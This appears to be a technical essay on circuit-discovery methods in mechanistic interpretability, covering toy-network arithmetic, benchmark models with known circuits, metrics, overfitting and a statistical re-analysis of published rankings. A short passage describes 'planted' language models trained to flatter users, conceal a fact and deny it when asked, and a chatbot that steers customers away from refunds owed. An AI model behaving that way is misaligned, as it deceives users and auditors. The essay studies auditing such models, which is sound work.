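# Overfitting circuit-discovery methods to benchmark models with known circuits

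## Models with known circuits and how a method can be overfitted to them

Circuit discovery is the automatic search for the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internals to work out what algorithm it runs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer has layers of attention heads, which move information between the words of a text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which process the information at each word separately. Researchers hope that circuit discovery will eventually help with audits, which search a model for undesired behaviour or aims that nobody knows of beforehand.

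Circuit-discovery methods are hard to compare because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary trained model. Early comparisons relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that such circuits probably contain superfluous connections and lack some important ones. The alternative is to use known models, which are networks whose makers deliberately built in a circuit or hidden behaviour. Developers can score every method against the truth on a fixed set of known models, called a suite.

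Benchmark suites are small, though, and their models are unusual. A developer who keeps adjusting a method until it does well on twenty toy networks may overfit it, so that it works well only on those networks. This raises the question of how far overfitting undermines the suites' rankings.

### A network with ten edges

A computation graph represents a network as components (nodes) joined by edges, which carry one component's output to another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) explain in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that each component in a transformer receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones, so an edge runs from every node to every later node. A toy transformer with five nodes in a row (an input, attention heads A and B, an MLP block C and an output) therefore has ten edges. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has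 32,491 edges.

Given a number x as input, head A outputs 2x and head B always outputs 5. C adds the input to the outputs of A and B, and the network's output depends only on C. The network therefore computes 3x + 5, so for x = 4 the result is 4 + 8 + 5 = 17.

Researchers find out which parts matter by ablation, which means overwriting the value that a component or edge carries (its activation) and observing the output. The result depends on the replacement value. Setting B to zero lowers the output from 17 to 12, so B looks important. Replacing B's activation with its value on another input, such as x = 1, changes nothing, because B outputs 5 there too. B supplies a constant but no information about x. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another input,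 deletes only the information that varies between inputs. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

Taking the replacement from another input is also called an interchange intervention. If the toy runs on the base input 4 but A is given the activation it has on the source input 1, which is 2, the output becomes 4 + 2 + 5 = 11. This is the output we would expect if A doubles the input, so the intervention tests a claim about what A computes as well as whether A matters.

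A circuit is a small part of the computation graph that is enough to produce the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Even in the toy model, which edges belong to the circuit depends on the kind of ablation. If ablation replaces values with those from another input, the circuit consists of Input→A, A→C, Input→C and C→Output. If it replaces them with zeros, the circuit also needs B→C.

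### How the methods choose edges

Conmy and colleagues proposed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that works backwards from the output to the input. At each edge, it swaps in the activation from a corrupted input, which resembles the real input but calls for a different answer, and measures how much this increases the difference between the output and the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. In the toy model, with 1 as the corrupted input, swapping the activation on A→C changes the output by 6, and swapping it on Input→C changes the output by 3. A threshold of 2 keeps both edges, while a threshold of 4 removes Input→C. The user chooses τ, the replacement values, the order in which ACDC visits edges, and the measure of difference, usually Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

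*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced subnetwork probing to find which of a language model's weights suffice for a given task. Each weight gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to improve accuracy on the task, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits by masking components instead of weights, with a mask of 0 replacing a component's activation with the corrupted one. After training, they round every mask to 0 or 1. The strength of the penalty, λ, controls how much of the model is kept. The user also chooses the length of training, the temperature of the random distribution that generates the masks, and whether to mask nodes or edges.

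ACDC runs the network again for each edge it tests, so testing many edges takes a lot of compute. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge at once from two forward runs and one backward run. An edge's score is the change in its activation (corrupted minus clean) times the slope of the loss at the receiving end, where the loss is any measure of the output the user chooses. The user then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. For A→C, with the toy's output as the measure, the change is 2 − 8 = −6 and the slope is 1, so EAP gives −6, which is exactly right because the toy is linear.

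Real networks are not linear, and on a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP's estimates and the measured effects (R² = 0.27). Averaged over three tasks, EAP still matched the circuits people had found by hand better than ACDC did. So a method can estimate effects poorly and still outperform another on a benchmark. EAP's user chooses k and the loss, but KL divergence doesn't work as the loss because it is at its minimum on the clean input, where all its gradients are zero.

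Zero slopes can also hide an important edge when a component's output is capped. Suppose C's output is capped at 15. At x = 4 the sum is 17, so a small change in A has no effect and EAP scores A→C at 0. Yet cutting that edge lowers the output from 15 to 11. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. With five steps, the points are 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4 and 4. The slope is 1 at the three lower points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.6 and the score is −3.6, close to the true −4. With ten steps, the score is −4.2.

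The number of steps is thus another setting (Hanna and colleagues used five), and so is the rule for turning scores into a circuit. One rule takes the top n edges, and another starts from the output and greedily adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. Three step counts, two losses, both selection rules and three kinds of ablation already make 36 variants of EAP-IG. A developer can also try other methods, since CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, includes thirteen discovery algorithms.

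### Three ways to make a known model

The most direct way to get a model with a known circuit is to write its weights without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLP blocks. The compiler traces the program into a graph of operations, lists the values that each variable can take, and translates each operation into an MLP block or attention head. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own directions in the network's shared memory, and writes out the weight matrices. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each token as an x or not, and an attention head averages the marks.

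The maker of a compiled model knows exactly how it works, but such models are very unlike trained ones. Lindner and colleagues concede that they are "not necessarily realistic". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that these models never represent several features in the same directions, as trained networks are thought to do.

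This affects tuning. On two Tracr models, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC performed poorly when they patched with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when they patched with zeros. The usual advice for ordinary language models is to prefer corrupted activations, because zeros can push a network so far from its normal state that it breaks even when the ablated part is unimportant. A developer who tuned ACDC only on compiled models would have chosen zeros.

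To make a semi-synthetic model, researchers prescribe a circuit and then train a network by gradient descent to follow it. This approach builds on interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Each of its two hidden units is meant to represent one input. The network gives the right answer on all four possible inputs, but it can fail when hidden activations are swapped in from other inputs. If the first unit's activation comes from (true, false) and the second's from (false, true), both units should represent "true" and the network should answer "true". Instead, the activations are 0.45 and 0.5, which fall short of the threshold of 1, so it answers "false". The network is right on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (81.25%). One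 training step on a failed swap raised this to 100% without changing its answers on ordinary inputs.

Gupta and colleagues found a flaw in this procedure. It intervenes only on components that correspond to parts of the prescribed circuit, so it leaves the others unconstrained. In their example, a network of three nodes should compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. Training can end with perfect accuracy and a circuit node that behaves as prescribed, while the other two nodes still affect the output. For instance, one might add x and the other subtract it, so that they cancel unless one is ablated. The supposed ground truth would then be false, and a method that correctly reported the extra nodes would be penalized.

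Their remedy, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), combines three losses:

- The interchange loss applies the same swap to the prescribed program and to the matching part of the network, and penalises any difference between their outputs.
- The strictness loss swaps the activation of a component that has no place in the circuit, and penalises the network if its answer is no longer the correct one for the base input.
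- The behaviour loss runs the network without any swap and penalises wrong answers.

Even with the strictness loss, a spare component can still contribute a constant, as head B does in the toy example, because swapping one 5 for another changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, the suite of small transformers on which they ranked five discovery methods.

The last kind, the planted model, is a complete language model that its makers train further on examples of a chosen behaviour, such as flattering the user or concealing a particular fact, until it shows the behaviour reliably. They may also train it to deny the behaviour when asked. Planted models are far larger than the other kinds and closer to what an auditor would face, and a later benchmark consists of 56 of them. But their makers know only what the model does, not which heads and MLP blocks produce the behaviour,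 so nobody can use these models to score a list of edges.

### Scoring a method

Where the true circuit is available, the usual score is edge AUROC: the probability that a method scores a random circuit edge above a random non-circuit edge. A coin-flipping method gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose that some method gives the toy's ten edges these scores:

| Edge | In the circuit? | Score |
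|---|---|---|
| C→Output | yes | 9.0 |
| A→C | yes | 6.1 |
| Input→A | yes | 5.8 |
| B→C | no | 2.4 |
| Input→Output | no | 1.9 |
| Input→C | yes | 1.5 |
| A→Output | no | 0.8 |
| Input→B | no | 0.3 |
| A→B | no | 0.2 |
| B→Output | no | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the four circuit edges with each of the six non-circuit edges gives 24 pairs. C→Output, A→C and Input→A each rank above all six non-circuit edges, and Input→C ranks above four, so the circuit edge ranks higher in 22 pairs. The edge AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. If Input→C moved up two places, the AUROC would be 1. On a graph this small, a trivial change in one edge's score can change the AUROC substantially. AUROC also depends only on the order of the edges, so it doesn't show where to put the threshold between circuit and non-circuit edges, which a user with an unfamiliar model has to choose.

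For ordinary models there is no answer key, and researchers fall back on faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark built mostly on ordinary language models, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures performance on the task, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. In the toy model, let m be the output, with x = 4 and a corrupted input of 1. Then m(N) is 17 and m(∅) is 8. A circuit that lacks the edge Input→C outputs 14, so f = 6/9 = 2/3.

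Faithfulness depends on circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best.

When edges are added one at a time in the table's order, f is 0 until the third edge completes a path from input to output and raises it to two thirds. It stays there until the sixth edge, Input→C, raises it to 1. The resulting CPR is 0.65 and the CMD is 0.35. A perfect ranking would place Input→C fourth, but its CPR would still be 0.72 rather than 1, and its CMD 0.28 rather than 0.

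The two areas add up to 1 in this example, but they don't always. Some components of real models push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out does better than the full model, so f rises above 1. This improves the circuit's CPR score but counts as an error in CMD. CMD is therefore the better metric for learning what the model does, including the components that push against the right answer.

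Agreement with a reference circuit is also different from faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both picked components that overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful.

### What can go wrong with a high score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as follows: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Mueller and colleagues considered this problem when they chose their tasks, noting that if everyone studies the same ones, the field may end up "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". For circuit discovery, it helps to divide the problem into three parts.

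Selection error is the part of a score that comes from choosing the variant that happened to do best on a few models. On any small suite, some variants score well by chance, and the top scorer is likely to be one of them. Testing it on new models of the same kind reveals the error.

The construction gap is the difference between a method's performance on models built the way the benchmark suite builds them and its performance on the models to be audited. Adding more models built the same way doesn't close this gap or even reveal it.

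The metric gap is the difference between what the benchmark measures and what an auditor needs to learn. It would remain even if the suite contained a thousand perfectly realistic models.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tries 36 variants of EAP-IG on five compiled models and reports the best one, which has a mean edge AUROC of 0.93. The same variant gets 0.87 on fifty new compiled models, so 0.06 of the reported score was selection error. Later, after much work, researchers establish the circuits of several ordinary language models, and the variant gets 0.71 on those. The further drop of 0.16 between the new compiled models and the ordinary ones is the construction gap.

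An auditor then uses EAP-IG to examine a shop's chatbot that steers customers away from refunds they are owed. EAP-IG needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for a specified task before it can score any edges, but the auditor does not yet know to test how the chatbot handles refunds. This is the metric gap, and even an AUROC of 1 on the benchmark would not have helped the auditor choose that task.

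How much overfitting to expect depends on how the developer used the suite. The mildest use is tuning settings. For a mask-based method, Mueller and colleagues searched six values of the sparsity penalty, from 0.01 down to 0.0000001, on a validation set. Choosing among six values can transfer less than three bits of information from the data to the method, so the method can memorise little.

Choosing among variants of a method is the same kind of selection with more options. Picking one of the 36 versions of EAP-IG amounts to only about five bits of information, but the best of 36 noisy scores will overstate the winner's performance more than the best of six. This selection also tends to go unreported, since a paper that presents one method need not mention the variants that were dropped.

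A developer can also train a method on the known circuits by fitting a model that predicts from an edge's features whether the edge belongs to the circuit. Every edge of every known model supplies a label, so the method can be fitted to thousands of labels. It can then learn whatever distinguishes circuit edges in the benchmark suite, including artifacts of the compiler or training procedure that ordinary models don't share.

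Redesigning a method after looking at its failures is the hardest case to assess, because nobody can measure how much information the designer carries from the benchmark into the method. It is also how most real progress happens. EAP-IG's designers built it after seeing why EAP fails where gradients are near zero, a problem that occurs in networks of every kind. Switching ACDC to zero ablation after watching it fail on Tracr models would also have been a redesign, but one fitted to a quirk of compiled weights. Both changes could raise the score on a suite of compiled models, and nobody could tell them apart from the score alone.

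## Ranking five methods on the small transformers of InterpBench

InterpBench, the suite that Gupta and colleagues built with Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), now contains 86 small transformers, but their published comparison of discovery methods uses only 16 of them, which follow circuits that Tracr compiled from short programs. A seventeenth follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "Ann and Bob came in, and Bob handed the keys to" with "Ann". The other 69 were added after the comparison.

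Each model runs a single algorithm. Case 3 computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, Case 19 removes consecutive duplicates from a list, and Case 33 checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. The circuits are tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the components of 84 of them, which have 163 components in total, or about two per circuit.

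Most of the later models run programs from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a collection of 121 RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 49 of these correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. InterpBench uses 59 of the programs, and 41 of those apply one fixed function to each item in a list separately, such as doubling a number or taking its sine. The suite is therefore much less varied than its total of 86 models suggests. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly argues that InterpBench has too few distinct model-task pairs to test whether a trained circuit finder generalises to new ones.

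### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues wanted models that resemble "natural" ones, meaning transformers that learned the same task through ordinary supervised training. They tested the resemblance in two ways.

The first test compared histograms of the weights. On Case 3, the KL divergence between the natural model's histogram and the other models' was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model.

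In the second test, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on the models at many thresholds, replaced every component it rejected with that component's average activation, and recorded the remaining accuracy. This gives each model a curve of accuracy against threshold. On 11 randomly chosen cases, the natural models' curves consistently correlated better with the SIIT models' curves than with the compiled models' curves. In a more detailed comparison, averaged over five cases, the correlation was 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the compiled models.

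These results are good evidence that SIIT models are more realistic than compiled ones. But the natural models in both tests are toy networks too, so the tests can't show that SIIT models resemble language models. They also don't show that the prescribed circuit is the true one. Models from the older, non-strict training looked slightly more natural than the SIIT models on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), but Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a substantial claim.

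Ordinary networks may also lack circuits as clean as the prescribed ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six circuits from the literature against the idealised properties of a circuit. The two hard-coded circuits fitted these properties well, but the four that researchers had found in trained transformers did not strictly meet them. Neither realism test covered gradients, which four of the five methods in the comparison depend on.

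### The ranking and its statistics

The five methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG with ten steps, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one with masks on nodes and one with masks on edges. Gupta and colleagues varied each method's threshold or sparsity penalty and computed its edge AUROC on each of the 16 models. ACDC, EAP-IG and the edge version of subnetwork probing did best, the node version came fourth, and EAP came last.

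Each pair of methods has a p-value and an effect size called A12. A12 is the probability that a score picked at random from the first method's 16 is higher than one picked at random from the second method's 16, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher. For ACDC against node subnetwork probing, A12 was 0.742 and p was about 0.0004.

These two numbers are inconsistent with the test the paper names, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent samples. Two sets of 16 scores make 256 pairs, and an A12 of 0.742 means that ACDC has the better score in about 190 of them. Chance would give 128, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The result is therefore 2.3 standard deviations above chance, which would give a p-value of about 0.02.

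The paper's Appendix D doesn't state the number of observations, but it gives the p-values to six decimal places, which is enough to work out which test was used. A different test with a similar name, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, pairs the two methods' scores on the same model. It ranks the 16 differences by size and calculates how often random plus and minus signs would produce a result at least as lopsided. Sixteen signs have 65,536 possible patterns, so an exact two-sided p-value must be a multiple of 1/32,768. The reported 0.000427 is 14/32,768, and four of the other nine p-values are 1, 2, 5 and 508 times 1/32,768. The signed-rank test can produce all five values with 16 models. The remaining five p-values are not multiples, which is expected if the two methods tied on some models, since software then usually switches to an approximation.

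The table gives the better method of each pair first. The last column is what an unpaired U-test on 16 scores each would give.

| Pair | A12 | Reported p | Unpaired p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC v EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
| EAP-IG v EAP | 0.889 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Edgewise probing v EAP | 0.887 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 |
| Node probing v EAP | 0.844 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| ACDC v node probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
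| EAP-IG v node probing | 0.684 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Edgewise v node probing | 0.645 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| ACDC v EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | 0.60 |
| ACDC v edgewise probing | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG v edgewise probing | 0.514 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

So the statistical unit was the model, the sample size was 16, and the test was almost certainly a paired test that the paper misnamed. The mistake doesn't weaken the main result. A paired test is the better choice because every method was run on the same models, and some models are harder than others. The p-value of 14/32,768 implies that node subnetwork probing beat ACDC on at most three of the 16 models, and only by small margins.

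With ten comparisons, however, some differences could appear significant by chance. Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this, leaves six significant differences. EAP is worse than all four other methods, and node subnetwork probing is worse than ACDC and EAP-IG. The data don't establish an order among the top three. Gupta and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models doesn't rule out a real difference. On Case 33, ACDC did worse than every method except EAP, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason for future work.

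ACDC's clear win over node subnetwork probing was a surprise, because Conmy and colleagues had found the two about equally good. Their comparison included three tasks on language models: IOI, completing Python documentation, and "greater-than", in which the model has to end a span of years with a later year than the first. When both methods used KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC was ahead by about 0.05 on all three tasks (0.869 to 0.823 on IOI, for example). With each task's own loss, subnetwork probing won two of the three. But even winning all three tasks gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25, so the earlier study could hardly have established a difference on language models, and the two studies conflict less than it seems.

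Part of node subnetwork probing's deficit may come from the scoring. The method selects nodes, and Gupta and colleagues count an edge as selected if both its ends are. In the ten-edge toy network from the previous section, a method that picks exactly the right nodes (Input, A, C and Output) is also counted as selecting the edges Input→Output and A→Output, which aren't in the circuit, so its edge AUROC is only 0.83.

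A later rerun suggests that the gap between EAP and EAP-IG is modest in practice. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran both methods on the same 16 cases and the IOI model, and counted the edges that each wrongly included or missed. EAP averaged 3.61 wrong edges and EAP-IG 2.98, and neither is a good result for circuits this small. On Case 13, whose circuit has three edges, both methods got five edges wrong, while an empty circuit would have got three wrong.

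### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues inspected the SIIT models by hand and found very small gradients. They suspect this is because they trained each model until it agreed with its program on 100% of the validation swaps. The small gradients could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which measures effects directly.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the margin is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then log(1 + e^(−margin)). At a margin of 10, the loss is almost 0 and its slope is −0.000045. If cutting an edge would change the margin to −10, the loss would rise by 10. EAP predicts a rise of only 0.0009 (the slope times the margin's change of −20), while EAP-IG with ten steps predicts 9.0.

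Small gradients alone don't lower the AUROC, because shrinking every edge's score by the same factor leaves the order of the edges unchanged. But EAP averages its scores over many inputs, which can change that order. The slope is about 400 times as steep at a margin of 4 as at 10, so the average depends almost entirely on the inputs where the model is least certain. Slopes inside the network can also flatten more on some paths than on others.

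The explanation fits EAP better than it fits subnetwork probing, whose edgewise version also follows gradients but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. The choice of loss may also matter. Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy for EAP on classification tasks, which make up 14 of the 16 cases. If they had used the margin, EAP's estimate in the example above would have been exact. The handicap may therefore come from using this loss with these models.

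A developer could easily tune a method to this quirk, for example by dividing EAP's scores on each input by the slope of the loss there, so that inputs on which the model is certain count as much as the others. This could help on InterpBench, where the models are certain about nearly everything. In a language model, a tiny slope may instead mean that the prompt makes the answer obvious for another reason, such as a repeated phrase. The change would then give hundreds of times more weight to prompts that reveal little about the task.

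A developer could also exploit the strictness loss. Rohan Gupta, the study's first author, later wrote that this loss drastically reduced the magnitude of some nodes outside the circuit. If a developer multiplied each edge's score by the size of the activations it carries, the method's score on InterpBench might well go up. But a component of GPT-2 can have large activations because it serves some other task. Either trick would widen the construction gap, and results on the suite would not show it.

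Those two changes are hypothetical, but patching with zeros, the setting that suits ACDC on compiled models, is a real case of the same kind. Conmy and colleagues found that it raised the edge AUROC on two of those models from 0.679 and 0.200 to 1.000, but lowered it on the three language-model tasks when ACDC used KL divergence:

| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
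| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |

### Whether the prescribed circuits are the true ones

SIIT trains a model with activations from other inputs, so Gupta and colleagues checked whether the circuits still hold under other kinds of ablation. Replacing the activation of a single component outside the circuit with its average had almost no effect. But in Case 4, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, replacing the activation with zeros changed the answer on at least 75% of inputs for half of these components.

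They concede that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but point out that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. There is also a harmless explanation, since zero ablation removes the constants that SIIT lets components outside the circuit contribute.

When the team replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages at once, the 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Case 3, which outputs a fraction, never came within 0.05 of the right value. It came within 0.25 on 84% of its outputs, but that is a generous tolerance for a number between 0 and 1. Constant activations can't explain these errors, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues attribute the errors to the severity of replacing so many activations at once.

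*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises the more worrying possibility that spare components could learn to back each other up. The original strictness loss swaps only one spare component at a time, so it would miss a pair in which either component can cover for the other and only removing both has an effect. The paper's revised training swaps each spare component with a probability of 50%, often several at once. The 69 later models in InterpBench use this revision, but the 16 models in the ranking came from the original procedure. If some of those 16 contain backups, a method that correctly reports the backup components loses points. The paper presents this as speculation, and the drop in accuracy fits either explanation.

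### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a method that succeeds on such small models may not succeed on large ones. But they describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits here won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. InterpBench's models are closer to a best case for the method, though, since each has a small graph, one task and a known answer. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue similarly that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. They conclude that researchers should use compiled models to test methods but not to develop them.

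The argument works only if the known models are easier in every way that matters to the method. They are smaller and each has only one task, but compiled models already provide a counterexample. With corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.200, far below chance, on the compiled model that reverses lists, and between 0.85 and 0.98 on the three language-model tasks. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the reference circuits for the language-model tasks are imperfect and the loss was different. Still, applying the worst-case rule to that compiled model would have rejected a method that works reasonably well on GPT-2.

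EAP is a similar case. It came last on InterpBench by a wide margin, yet it had beaten ACDC when Syed and colleagues compared both methods against circuits that researchers had found by hand. Its failure on InterpBench could come from how the models were made, plausibly through their small gradients.

Researchers could settle this by saving copies of each SIIT model at several points in training, before agreement with the program reaches 100%, and scoring EAP on all of them. They could also replace cross-entropy with the margin. If EAP's score recovers while the circuit stays in place, the training or the loss caused the low score, which is then weak evidence about how EAP performs on language models. If EAP still scores poorly when the gradients are of ordinary size, the worst-case argument becomes much stronger.

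Some failures on InterpBench probably carry over to language models. EAP has trouble with flat slopes there too, and Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP-IG works better than EAP in language models. A low score is a good reason to look for the cause, because whether the method is likely to fail elsewhere depends on that cause.

Larger models with known circuits, each performing many tasks, would strengthen the argument, but they are hard to build. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers in which several circuits share one MLP block, but they didn't get as far as testing whether individual neurons served more than one task. Gupta has since given up on the approach, writing that "Things don't scale". The team took a long time to get the training to work even on Tracr's small circuits, and the number of interventions grows exponentially in larger models unless researchers find a better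 way to choose them.

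## The MIB leaderboard, with one known circuit beside four language models

Because larger models with known circuits are hard to build, the main benchmark for circuit discovery uses ordinary language models and only one known circuit. In the circuit track of MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compare methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a harder part. They pair a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves twelve pairs. The known circuit is in a small semi-synthetic transformer from InterpBench that also performs IOI.

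MIB scores the twelve pairs by CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better) and CMD (the curve's distance from 1, where lower is better). It reports an edge AUROC only for the semi-synthetic model.

### What the private test sets hold out

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how MIB divides its prompts. Each task has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, a public test set, and a private test set that entrants never see. For IOI, the private set contains 1,000 sentences with names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test sets. For the multiple-choice task, it contains only 50 questions.

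Entrants run their method themselves on the public prompts and upload only the resulting circuits or edge scores, which the organisers then test on the private prompts. This catches circuits that fit the training prompts too closely. For example, a mask trained on a few thousand sentences might keep edges that help only with particular names, and its score would drop when the names change.

The private test set can't reveal whether a method fits the four models too closely, because it tests the method on those same models. A developer who chose the number of EAP-IG steps because it worked well for IOI in GPT-2 will be scored on IOI in GPT-2 again. Mueller and colleagues found that private scores were close to public ones, so their methods had probably not overfitted to the prompts. But the whole field could still adapt to a handful of tasks, which is the danger they raise in their footnote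 about hill-climbing.

Repeated submissions weaken even the protection against fitting the prompts. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a competition run on MIB, allowed each entrant two submissions a week, so an entrant could see about 22 private scores between the opening in mid-May and the August 1 deadline. On a test of 50 questions, the best of 22 similar circuits could easily lead by luck.

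### The known circuit against the language models

MIB offers a rare chance to check whether methods that do well on a known circuit also do well on real models. The table shows Mueller and colleagues' results for a random ranking and four versions of edge attribution patching (EAP). The EAP versions use different ablations. One EAP-IG version varies the input between the corrupted and clean runs, as in the method described earlier, and the other varies the activations inside the network. The last column averages the eleven CMD scores reported for the language models, with addition and subtraction counted as one task.

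| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | All language models (mean CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| EAP, corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

EAP-IG on activations has the highest AUROC on the known circuit, but only by 0.03 over EAP with average activations. On the language models, it does slightly worse than EAP-IG on inputs, which has the lowest AUROC of the four methods on the known circuit. Most of the gap on the language models comes from the ARC questions in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG on activations has a CMD of 0.30 on the easy part and 0.37 on the harder part, compared with 0.11 and 0.22 for EAP-IG on inputs.

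The results differ most for exact edge activation patching, which one would expect to be the most reliable method because it cuts each edge in turn and measures the effect instead of estimating it from gradients. It gets 0.28 on the known circuit, far below the random ranking, but has the best score of any method on the same task in GPT-2.

Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the order of its edges would give 0.72, slightly better than EAP-IG on inputs. Its scores may well contain information about the circuit but rank the edges in the wrong order, perhaps because of how the ranking treats edges with negative effects. Chance could also play a part, since the random ranking's 0.44 is 0.06 below its expected value, and several of the real methods differ from each other by no more than that.

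Information flow routes, a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita that traces which components contribute most to the sums inside a network, shows the opposite pattern. It scores 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as EAP-IG on inputs, but does far worse than that method on most of the language models. A developer who tested only on the known circuit would have considered the two methods equally good and rejected exact patching.

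Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n methods without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Mueller and colleagues' results have eleven rows with scores for both the known circuit and IOI in GPT-2, counting the random ranking. Applied to the rounded scores, the formula gives about 0.14, so the two rankings barely agree.

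Nearly all of this depends on exact patching, which comes last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2. Its d is therefore 10 and its d² is 100, which alone lowers the correlation by 600/1,320, or 0.45. If exact patching is removed, the ranks of the other ten rows shift slightly and their correlation is about 0.5. Part of that correlation comes from the random ranking, which does badly in both columns.

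Neither figure is conclusive. With ten rows, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and several of these rows are methods closely related to EAP. The data are compatible with known circuits being anything from a useless guide to GPT-2 to quite a good one.

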